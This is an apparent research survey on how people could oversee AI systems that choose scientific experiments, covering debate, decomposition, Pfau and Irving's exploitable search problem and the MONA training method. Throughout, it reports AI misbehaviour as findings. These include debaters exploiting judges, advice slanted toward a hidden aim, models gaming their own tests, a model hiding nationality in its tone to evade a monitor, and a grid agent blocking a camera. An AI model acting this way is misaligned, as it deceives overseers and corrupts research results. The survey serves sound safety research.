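Language models played four games in which one side tried to defeat an overseer. Engels and colleagues used the results to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each trusted system checked a somewhat stronger one, up to a total gap of 400 points. The calculated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding hidden faults in code, and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. All four rates fall when the systems are stronger.

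Debate did best partly because stronger judges judged better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge in the main test. But this result came from a set of general-knowledge questions, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other. Advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

Training may change how debaters behave. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. They cite another in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

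### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses simulated debates to rank hypotheses before anyone tests them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a team of agents built on the language model Gemini. A scientist states a research goal, and the agents propose hypotheses, review them against the literature, rank them, and combine or refine the best ones. *Co-Scientist* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement accompanying the work's publication in *Nature* in May 2026, calls the ranking a "tournament of ideas".

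Each match compares two hypotheses. For high-ranked hypotheses, a ranking agent simulates a scientific debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability. Lower-ranked ones get a single comparison. The agent also picks the winner, a role that Irving and colleagues gave to a human judge. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200 and gains or loses points with each match. One rated 1,400 should beat a new one about three times in four. The rating therefore measures how often the AI prefers a hypothesis, and somebody still has to check whether the AI prefers true ones.

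Gottweis and colleagues checked this first on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. Simulated debates also made the comparisons less dependent on the order of the ideas, and more accurate among the highest-rated ideas.

The system did much worse on new findings. Gottweis and colleagues built a test from 200 recent biology papers whose results Gemini could not have seen in training, and they blocked search results that gave the answer away. They measured how well the reviewing agent's scores separated correct ideas from incorrect ones, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. The agent scored 0.52, or 0.60 when it used lessons from earlier reviews and debates. The test used review scores rather than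 Elo ratings, but they come from the same system and concern the kind of question an overseer would ask.

Some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses held up in laboratory tests. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, cancer specialists reviewed 30 top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs and chose five to test. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes. The specialists then chose three drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and one, KIRA6, worked. In five of seven drug combinations, the drugs were clearly more effective together than expected in one type of leukaemia cell. The same was true of three combinations in another type, and two combinations succeeded in both. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts selected three top-ranked biological targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers.

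Researchers also asked Co-Scientist to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked explanation matched a discovery they had already made but not yet published. This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can produce a correct hypothesis, but the people judging this one already knew the answer.

These results don't show whether drugs with higher Elo ratings were more likely to succeed. The specialists chose the single drugs from the top of the list using their own knowledge of the disease, and nobody tested a comparable set of low-ranked drugs. The success rate of three in five could be due to the ratings, the specialists' choices, or existing evidence for some of the drugs. The experts' contribution was important but took little time. In the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and reviewing and selecting candidates took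 roughly three hours. This fits the system's stated purpose, which is to assist researchers and not to replace them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Co-Scientist guards against dangerous research mainly with separate classifiers that reject hazardous research goals, rather than with the tournament. In a preliminary test with 1,200 hazardous goals and about 2,000 safe ones, written by language models, the system passed every check.

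### What only the run can show

Irving and colleagues noted in their original paper that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the digit experiment, each pixel the judge saw was a small piece of the truth. The programming problems had tests, and the questions about mirror life had answers in the literature. But when nobody has run an experiment, neither debater has the result, and no argument can show it to the judge. None of the controlled experiments above tested debate about which experiment to run.

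A debate can still expose many flaws that are present before the experiment is run. A critic could have pointed out that GPT-5's plate of glucose and ribose lacked DNA, and a judge with little knowledge of the method could have confirmed this from the recipe. For the A-Lab's compound of tin and antimony, a critic could have objected that the planned X-ray measurement would not establish what the laboratory had made. In the yeast laboratory, a critic might ask why nobody had considered bacteria. Such objections concern faulty reasoning, ignored evidence or a missing alternative, and each gives the judge something to check.

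A debate about KIRA6 before the experiment could have covered the protein that the drug blocks, earlier research on that protein in leukaemia, and whether anyone had already tried the drug, but the sensitivity of each cell type had to be measured. In the experiment, 10 nanomolar was enough to halve the growth of one type of leukaemia cell, while two other types needed 870 and 1,750. Those two were less sensitive than the non-cancerous cells used for comparison, which needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues could suggest reasons for this pattern once they had the results.

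Agents can also debate how likely a result is, rather than what it will be. This is a better question for an overseer, since the experts in SciPredict could often tell which results were unpredictable. But the judges in Carro's experiments had to pick one of two statements. If the evidence supports both forecasts equally, a judge who must name a winner can reward only the more persuasive debater, and training on many such verdicts would teach persuasion. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator answer with a probability, but it still has to end in a question that a person can judge. For a new reaction, that question may be whether a particular bond will break at 80 degrees, and possibly no one involved knows the answer.

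Elasky's first condition also makes it doubtful that debate would improve forecasts, if the condition applies outside code and logic. The condition requires a critic to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and in SciPredict the models predicted results about as badly as the experts did. Forecasters trained for a particular field might have an advantage over the judge. Even then, two AI debaters may share a blind spot, as the agents that ranked experiments for Tu and colleagues often did, and a critic that relies on the same rule of thumb as the proposer has no reason to challenge it.

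*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a strict standard for when a person's checks should count as evidence. Its theory covers only a person questioning a single AI about claims that are definitely true or false. A passed check counts only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however cleverly the AI answered. For example, an organiser can test the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking one of its 20 requirements at random. If there is a conflict, the check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, so each passed check adds a measurable amount of evidence.

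An overseer could apply this standard to a plate layout or a list of reagents. It is much harder to apply to the claim that an experiment will succeed, because nobody knows how often a round of questions would fail to expose a false forecast. Zhang and colleagues allow questions that only clarify a claim, but such questions add no evidence for it.

The same limit affects judgements of danger. One sound objection is enough to stop an experiment. For example, if a critic points out that two reagents form an explosive mixture, the judge can look it up. A critic's failure to find a hazard is weaker evidence. How much it should reassure the judge depends on how often that critic has caught real hazards before, which none of these debate experiments measured.

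## Can a proposal be split into parts that people can check?

In a debate, the opponent decides which part of an argument the judge examines. Decomposition can work without an opponent. People or AI systems answer each smaller question and combine the answers. An overseer who can't tell whether an experiment will succeed may still be able to check whether it has a control.

### Building hard answers from easier ones

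*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way to train an AI on questions that no person can answer or judge alone. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly. Early in training the AI's answers are useless, so the person can answer only questions that are easy enough to do without help. Once the AI has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer the subquestions of slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

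The main example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. Learning from real results would mean waiting about ten years for each result. A person could instead ask copies of the AI to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their costs and look for risks, and each of these questions can be split further. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how much risk a city should accept, so the AI has to learn those from the person as well.

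Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A short program split up the problems in place of a person. The AI learned to solve all five, at worst somewhat more slowly than a system trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say these results are not evidence about whether people can split up real tasks.

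The finished AI also answers directly, without working through the subquestions. It may use a different method from the person's, so an overseer can't assume that the original split explains the answer.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to judging an AI's work. In reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an AI's results, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and its predictions become the AI's reward. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained this way on easier tasks help the person judge the results of the next, more capable system.

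Leike and colleagues presented the recursive method as a research direction and did not test it. One of their examples is an AI that runs experiments and writes a paper. A helper AI would check that the experiments were done correctly and that the paper is clear, interesting, new and faithful to the results. These checks happen after the experiments are over. The method assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, but someone approving an experiment before it runs has no outcome to judge.

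### Splitting questions about scientific papers

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tried splitting on real scientific text. They worked at Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit. Their workflow had five steps:

1. Split a task into a few subtasks that a language model can do.
2. Run the subtasks on examples with known answers.
3. Score the results.
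4. For each wrong answer, search the record of the run for the subtask that failed.
5. Improve that subtask, perhaps by splitting it further, and return to step 2.

One task was to say whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Elicit's existing method answered from the one paragraph of the paper that it rated most relevant. It missed the placebo in 14 of the test trials and, according to the records, had chosen an unhelpful paragraph every time. The new version answered the question separately for each paragraph and combined the answers.

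| Task | Test items | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of this improvement didn't require an elaborate split. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on the first task, although it described only 10% of the placebos correctly. Reppert and colleagues also wrote subtasks that copied how they read a trial themselves, listing each group of participants and asking whether it received a placebo. The records showed that these subtasks contributed almost nothing, so a split that seems natural to a person may not produce better answers.

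The person supervising this work always had the correct answer, so they could tell when a subtask needed attention. An overseer approving a new experiment has no such answer. Most of the gains came from helping 2022 models find the right passages in a long paper. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so splitting is now more useful for giving people something to check than for improving the answers.

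Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shah that compared two ways to find the faulty step in an agent's work. Re-running the work with one step changed identified the faulty step far more reliably than having a judge read the record, which did little better than chance. Re-running is practical for software, but in a laboratory it means repeating the experiment. In both settings, it can find the fault only after the first run.

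### Which parts of an experiment can a person check?

None of these studies split up a proposed experiment. The closest guide is the survey by Ding and colleagues, which describes what a design needs before its result can count for or against a hypothesis.

Suppose an AI in the yeast laboratory proposes to divide one culture of the slow yeast among six flasks. Three get the amino acid and three get the same volume of water. All six stay in the current incubator for 24 hours, and then a sensor measures how cloudy they are. An overseer could split the decision like this:

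| Question | Answer before the run |
|---|---|
| Does only one thing differ between the groups? | Yes. The flasks share a culture, an incubator and a finishing time. |
| Is there a control? | Yes. The flasks with water show how the yeast grows without the amino acid. |
| Would the result tell the explanations apart? | Yes, for the two on the list. If the amino acid is missing, the fed flasks should be cloudier. If the incubator is too warm, all six should grow slowly. |
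| Are there enough repeats? | Perhaps. It depends on how much identical flasks usually vary, which earlier records may show. |
| Has the AI said which comparison will count? | Yes, cloudiness at 24 hours. |
| Will the fed flasks be cloudier? | Nobody knows. |

A person can answer most of these questions without an opinion on why the yeast is slow. If the AI had proposed feeding the yeast and moving it to a cooler incubator at the same time, faster growth would have fitted both explanations. Ding and colleagues consider this kind of mistake the least audited part of AI-designed research. An agent may change a method, a dataset and a setting together, then credit the improvement to its new idea.

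The overseer also needs to know how many other tests the AI plans to run. Suppose it tries 20 amino acids, none of which helps, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one amino acid appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the AI reported only that one, the overseer would find nothing wrong with the experiment. Ding and colleagues therefore want agents to name the main comparison in advance and disclose every test they attempted.

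The survey finds that current systems rarely make these checks. Systems that assess their own hypotheses tend to check the wording, such as whether a hypothesis is specific and mentions something measurable, and seldom check which comparison would settle it. In work by Lew and colleagues that the survey cites, models given only a topic and a research question proposed hypotheses that strayed from the eventual finding. The hypotheses came closer as the models received more details of the experiment. An AI may therefore need a person to supply part of the experimental design that the person hopes to get from it.

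Nobody can answer the last question in the table without running the experiment. Ding and colleagues describe automated methods that come close in special cases. In some tests, an AI tries to rediscover a published finding that it hasn't seen. A system called Popper designs and runs statistical tests to try to refute a hypothesis. These methods need either a known finding or a test that can run immediately. A new hypothesis often has neither, and Ding and colleagues conclude that only the experiment can then verify it.

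The check on whether the experiment can tell explanations apart covers only the explanations that somebody has listed, and expected information gain has the same limit. This proposal would pass the check even if bacteria, which nobody listed, were slowing the yeast.

### An expert review of 292 proposals

*DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a human review of AI-written proposals that were split in a similar way. The system develops hypotheses, mostly in medicine and biology, and writes each one in four parts: a claim, a plan for investigating it, criteria for reading the result, and alternative explanations.

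One proposal used hospital records to study patients leaving intensive care. Its hypothesis was that a repeated mismatch between two signs of kidney recovery might help predict who would die or return within 48 hours. The plan compared predictions made with and without this information. The hypothesis would be supported if the mismatch consistently improved the predictions, and weakened if the effect faded after adjusting for other factors. An alternative explanation was that sicker patients have both the mismatch and worse outcomes.

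The 27 reviewers were doctors, medical students and doctoral students in bioscience, with three senior supervisors. They assessed 292 proposals without knowing which model had written them or how an AI grader had scored them. They rated each proposal's overall value, then gave it 1 to 4 points on six criteria:

- importance
- advance over known work
- plausible claims that stay within the evidence
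- fit with the available data
- treatment of alternative explanations
- how informative the results would be

They also gave a separate verdict on whether the design had no serious flaw, a fixable one or a fatal one, and could answer "can't judge" if they lacked evidence or expertise. Without the separate verdict, good marks for importance and plausibility could hide a defect that makes the experiment worthless.

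Zhong and colleagues don't report how many of the 292 proposals had fixable or fatal flaws, or how often reviewers agreed. Without these figures, an overseer can't tell from the review how common design flaws are in AI proposals or whether one reviewer's verdict is reliable.

They do show fatal flaws in one example, a series of revisions to a proposal based on the same hospital records. Over successive versions, the AI fixed the starting time, matched each variable to a field in the data and defined the thresholds for acute kidney injury, and the average rating rose from 2.83 to 3.50. Two sibling versions never defined the thresholds, and their flaws were judged fatal. A person can notice a missing threshold without knowing what the data will show.

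The ratings were mixed. The system's model, DiscoveryRSI-27B, scored higher than GPT-6 Luna on importance (3.10 against 2.94) and plausible claims (3.37 against 3.16), and the two tied on advance over known work. GPT-6 Luna scored higher on data fit, alternative explanations and informative results, the criteria closest to the design checks. DiscoveryRSI-27B was better at revising. Its revisions raised the human rating in 41% of cases and lowered it in 12%, compared with 25% and 31% for GPT-6 Luna, but its average gain was only 0.07 points per revision.

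An AI grader had scored the model's designs much higher after two rounds of training. For example, its score for how clearly a result could refute the hypothesis rose from 4.00 to 6.20 out of 10. This compares the model with its earlier version, so it doesn't contradict the human ratings. But Zhong and colleagues say they haven't yet calibrated the AI grader against independent experts, so an overseer shouldn't substitute its scores for human review.

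The reviewers judged only written plans. Si and colleagues found that scores for written ideas often predicted the finished projects' scores poorly, and nobody has yet checked whether the scores for these 292 proposals would be better predictors.

### When every part passes and the whole fails

Splitting a proposal into parts can leave something out. Leike and colleagues warn that if an evaluation neglects one aspect of a task, training may push the AI in an undesirable direction on that aspect. An AI rewarded for experiments that change one variable and have good controls could learn to propose such experiments about trivial questions. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list of checks and another look for omissions, but the second AI may overlook the same things as the first.

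Small errors can also add up. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of judging each of ten parts correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten judgements are right is only about 60%. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow as AI systems help to train their successors, or whether several systems checking one another could keep them small.

Even correct parts can lead to a wrong answer. Press and colleagues, cited by Reppert and colleagues, tested language models on questions that require several facts. When a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Those were 2022 models, and prompting them to ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed the gap. But people who review a proposal part by part also have to combine their judgements, and they may do this badly even if each judgement is correct.

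A series of experiments can fail as a whole in the same way. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* points out that every project in a programme may look plausible on its own even if they all depend on one mistaken assumption. The yeast laboratory could run 20 well-controlled feeding tests, one for each amino acid, and never learn that bacteria were the problem. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the first description of the problem shaped every later proposal. The paper recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the programme's assumptions. An overseer can't do this by approving proposals one at a time.

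### When sound advice leans one way

An AI with aims of its own could produce such a pattern on purpose. In *Unexploitable search*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem. Their main example is advice on which experiments to prioritise. Many answers are acceptable, so an AI could give sound advice every time while consistently failing to mention something the researchers had overlooked. Each answer would score highly, but the way the AI chose among good answers would cause harm.

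Pfau and Irving want the AI to choose randomly among good answers, so that it can't favour those that serve a hidden aim. They focus on low-stakes work, where harm could build up over many such answers. The problem overlaps with one that the training method MONA addresses by changing how the AI is rewarded.

Requiring an AI to randomize its wording would help little, because it could vary its phrasing and still give the same slanted advice. One proposed alternative is a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some possible answers as bad. Alice, who can't see the test, then gives an answer. She wins if the test doesn't label her answer as bad. If it does, Bob wins only by giving an answer that passes the test and scores about as well as hers.

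Suppose ten experiments would be equally good next steps in the yeast laboratory, and three of them would reveal a faulty growth sensor. An adviser that always picks one of the other seven gives good advice every time, yet the fault stays hidden. Bob can beat this adviser with a test that labels any experiment that wouldn't reveal the fault, because he can offer one of the three that would. Bob can exploit any predictable preference this way, so Alice does best by choosing at random. Over twelve such choices, the probability that a random adviser would miss the fault every time is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%.

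The argument depends on what Pfau and Irving call the symmetric solutions assumption, which is that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar visible score. This holds if a bad answer is a good answer with a flaw that someone could remove without lowering the score much. Choosing at random would then make at least half of Alice's answers good, which they describe as a weak goal to start from. The assumption could fail in research if the neglected experiment were slow or expensive, because the better advice would then score noticeably lower.

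Their analysis also assumes the players have unlimited computing power, and they don't know how well the game would work without it. To make training practical, they suggest limiting Bob to tests that a short instruction can describe, but this works only if short instructions can pick out every kind of bad answer. Alice and Bob might also share a bad aim and cooperate.

One objection in the published discussion below the proposal is that the advice example is really sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. On this view, a judge would prefer advice that mentioned the overlooked problem to advice that didn't, so ordinary comparison or debate should be enough whenever people can recognise the problem once someone points it out. The reply is that a convincing explanation may be hard to find, and that people who see only a few steps may be unable to see a pattern spread over many. This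 is a fair answer for a long campaign, where an overseer may approve each experiment without reviewing the whole series.

Another objection is that Bob could reverse a test so that it labels good answers as bad. An adviser that always gave good answers would then lose, and the game might encourage bad answers half the time. The reply is that truly bad answers are rare among high-scoring ones, so choosing among them at random would mostly produce good advice. But the reply includes a concession that keeping the total risk near zero, as high-stakes work requires, would take a very strong assumption that probably fails in cases such as hidden faults in code. The more realistic goal is to make it hard for many answers to serve the same hidden aim.

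The critic would prefer to penalise the AI when its work departs from how a capable person would continue, which would discourage highly unusual choices even if nobody knew what was wrong with them. According to the reply, this needs a steady supply of human examples and may limit the AI to human ability, which defeats the purpose when the AI is supposed to find experiments that people wouldn't. Nobody in the exchange had compared the methods experimentally, so both sides rely on argument.

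A convincing test, according to Pfau and Irving, would be to train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and see whether the flaws return to their normal rate. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists problems on which the institute knows of no earlier work, including a simple benchmark for exploitable search and a protocol for testing solutions.

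The same agenda mentions advice on experimental design as a task where feedback arrives only after the experiment. For such tasks, UK AISI is interested in consistency training, which rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other, without a person marking them right or wrong. This has worked well on short questions with clear variants, such as a statement and its logical equivalent. For a question like which experiment to run next, the model would have to find which other answers its advice should agree with, and researchers don't know whether checking a limited number of them would be enough.

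## Should an AI be rewarded for its plan or for the result?

A developer who trains an AI to choose experiments has to decide what to reward. The developer can give an outcome reward only after seeing the experiment's result, whereas process supervision can reward a plan before anyone runs it. Researchers first compared the two methods on mathematics problems with known answers.

### The mathematics experiments

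In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on word problems for schoolchildren. Some models learned only from whether their final number was right, while others learned from worked solutions or from people's judgements of individual steps. The researchers counted wrong final answers and, separately, correct final answers whose working contained at least one wrong step.

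The type of feedback made little difference to the accuracy of the final answers, but it made more difference to the reasoning. When a second model helped pick the best of many attempts, models trained on final answers got 16.6% of the problems wrong, and models that imitated human solutions got 14.8% wrong. With final-answer training, 12.4% of the correct answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These reasoning-error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 2.1% and 0.5% if we count only errors that both raters saw, and 22.8% and 7.1% if we count errors that either rater saw.

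Uesato and colleagues closed much of the gap without labels for individual steps. They trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and using its predictions as the reward cut reasoning errors to 5.5%. The model's scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final answers it had learned from, though this may hold only for simple arithmetic problems.

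*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People working for OpenAI labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. One reward model was trained on these labels and another on final answers, and each then picked the best of many solutions to each new problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than the model trained on answers. On recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, the model trained on steps scored 72.9% and the other 63.8%. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better when smaller models learned from identical sets.

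A final-answer check gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Labels on each step catch this and also show where a wrong solution makes its first error. Lightman and colleagues tested only how well the reward models picked solutions, and did not use them to train a problem-solver.

### Why experiments are harder to grade

A wrong step in algebra is wrong whatever happens afterwards, and a competent person can find it. Some steps in Lightman's data were harder to label because they were valid but poor suggestions, and labellers could mark these as neutral. Most choices in a research plan are like these steps, better or worse than an alternative rather than right or wrong.

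The result is also a less reliable guide than a final answer in mathematics, because luck affects it. Suppose a sound plan has a 60% chance of finding out why the yeast grows slowly, and a poor plan has a 30% chance. If the laboratory tries each plan once, the poor plan will do better in 12% of cases (0.3 × 0.4) and the two will tie in 46%, so a reward for the result would favour the sound plan in only 42%.

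Luck averages out over thousands of attempts, but a developer can seldom run that many yeast experiments, as it can with mathematics problems. Reward hacking does not average out, because if an AI learns to cloud the flask so that the yeast appears to have grown, more attempts will only reinforce that behavior.

### How MONA works

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method in which a plan is judged without using its results. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes two or more steps that earn a high reward together but not separately. This is hard to spot because the first step can look harmless.

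In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose the action that maximises

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards expected for later actions, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This sum is how the AI learns to plan ahead, and also how it learns to set up a trick now that will pay off later. Under MONA, the AI instead maximises

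r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward for the action and r_A is the overseer's approval. The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is "myopic" because it looks no further than the current step. The overseer supplies the foresight.

Suppose an AI in the yeast laboratory first picks a growth sensor and then treats the yeast. One sensor is hard to fool, but the other reads any cloudy liquid as growth. With γ set to 1, the rewards might be:

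| | Reliable sensor | Easily fooled sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the choice | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Later reward for measured growth | 0.6 | 1.0, by clouding the liquid |
| Total under ordinary training | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Reward for the choice under MONA | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the sensor that can be fooled, while MONA favours the reliable one, even though the overseer has never thought of the clouding trick and only mildly prefers good equipment.

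Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent trained with MONA chooses an action, its objective gives it no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, and an AI might still attempt a longer trick for reasons unrelated to this training.

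The approval must not depend on the action's actual result. If the overseer waited for the growth reading before approving the choice of sensor, the clouded flask would raise the approval, and the AI would again have an incentive to use the trick.

### Three tests and a broken rule

Two of the three tests of MONA used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps, and the third used a simple game on a grid. None involved choosing experiments. In all three, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action.

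In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, regardless of how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

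The second task concerned invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor did not detect this, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

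In the grid game, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both into the hole and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, agents could still do well without cheating, but with large errors they had to plan more than one step ahead.

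They also broke their own rule in the loan task. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker, instead of asking a model to rate it, and based the approval on how good the resulting decision was. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because this led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision. Looking only one step ahead did not prevent this once the approval contained information about the outcome.

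Approval can come from several sources, and Farquhar and colleagues rank them roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how far the action would help them finish the task themselves | Limits the AI to plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | Excludes plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
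| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, judges the action | May approve a trick because it foresees that the trick will work |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The AI can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task in reality | Gives the same incentives as ordinary training |

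They expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main tests. An AI that forecasts research results better than its overseer would be one of the stronger predictors. It might correctly forecast a high growth reading because it expects the flask to be clouded. An overseer who rewarded the plan based on that forecast would be rewarding the trick of clouding the flask.

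### What approval costs

An agent trained with MONA gives up good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by how promising they looked would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

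An agent trained with MONA could still outperform its overseer, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised. The agent could also explain its plan before the overseer decides, but that gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer to approve a bad one.

AlphaGo could safely learn baffling moves because winning at Go has an exact definition. A move that wins more games is better, whether or not anyone understands it. Laboratories seldom have such an exact measure of success. If an AI makes a baffling choice in a yeast experiment and the growth reading rises, the yeast may have grown more, or the choice may only have affected the sensor.

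This makes the loss especially large in research, where the most valuable experiment may be one whose merit nobody can see beforehand. Approval is also likely to be inaccurate, as reviewers' scores were in Si's study of research ideas. The errors in the grid game were random, but Si's reviewers erred systematically, often assuming that a proposed method would work. A reward based on their scores would teach an AI to propose the kinds of ideas reviewers overrate.

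In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought it was probably unnecessary while people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, and they recommended better monitoring first. They expected this to change as AI systems became more capable. In their view, MONA is most useful when measured outcomes are an imperfect guide and the overseer doesn't trust their own ability to check the intermediate steps.

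They make an exception when even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Training an AI against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. The loan task had a weak monitor.

The developer also has to decide how much work counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Some experiments cannot meet both conditions. For example, a single experiment might make a virus spread more easily, and MONA would add nothing to the overseer's own judgement of that experiment.

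### When both rewards favour the same experiment

Rewarding an AI for good steps (a process reward) does not reduce its performance if it leads the AI to the same choices as rewarding it for good results. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, October 2026) gives the exact condition for this. In every situation the AI might face, any action with the highest total process reward must also be among those with the best expected final outcome. The two rewards can still differ greatly in size.

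A process reward that looks only at immediate progress often fails this condition. Suppose the yeast laboratory has two runs left, and its growth sensor is so noisy that a test yields only 0.03 bits of information. Using one run to recalibrate the sensor would yield no information itself but would raise the yield of the next test to 0.53 bits. An AI rewarded for immediate information would run two noisy tests and gain about 0.06 bits, while one rewarded for what it knows at the end would recalibrate first and gain 0.53 bits.

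Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a game that resembles experiment selection more closely than any test of MONA does. A small model had to identify a hidden target. It could pay a fee to use tools that gave noisy evidence, and had to decide which tool to use next and when to stop and answer. The game was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best strategy.

Models rewarded for the final answer came closest to that strategy. Models rewarded for immediate progress behaved more like a rule that values each test as though it were the last. A larger language model that played the game through written descriptions showed the same difference, even when Wu and colleagues reworded the descriptions.

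The researchers then varied how much credit an action received for later progress, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The models moved from the short-sighted rule towards the best strategy when the credit was between 0.5 and 0.7. By 0.95, the process reward no longer favoured a wrong action in any of the test situations, and further increases made almost no difference. The game gave the models exact information about each tool, and the researchers wrote the process reward by hand, so the results don't show how well a learned or human judge would do.

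Giving an action credit for later progress also makes multi-step reward hacking possible. This did no harm in Wu's game, because the final reward measured whether the answer was right and the model could not tamper with it. In a laboratory with a sensor that can be fooled, the AI would also get credit for preparing to fool the sensor. Under MONA, the overseer supplies the foresight instead, and could approve the recalibration because they know it will help later. This would satisfy Wu's condition only if the overseer always gave the highest score to one of the best actions, and nobody can be sure of that when the hypothesis is untried.

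### Researchers scored only on results

Anthropic tried almost the opposite design. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents choose and run their own experiments and scored them only on the results. The scores guided the agents' search but were not used to retrain the underlying model. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, explains that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success.

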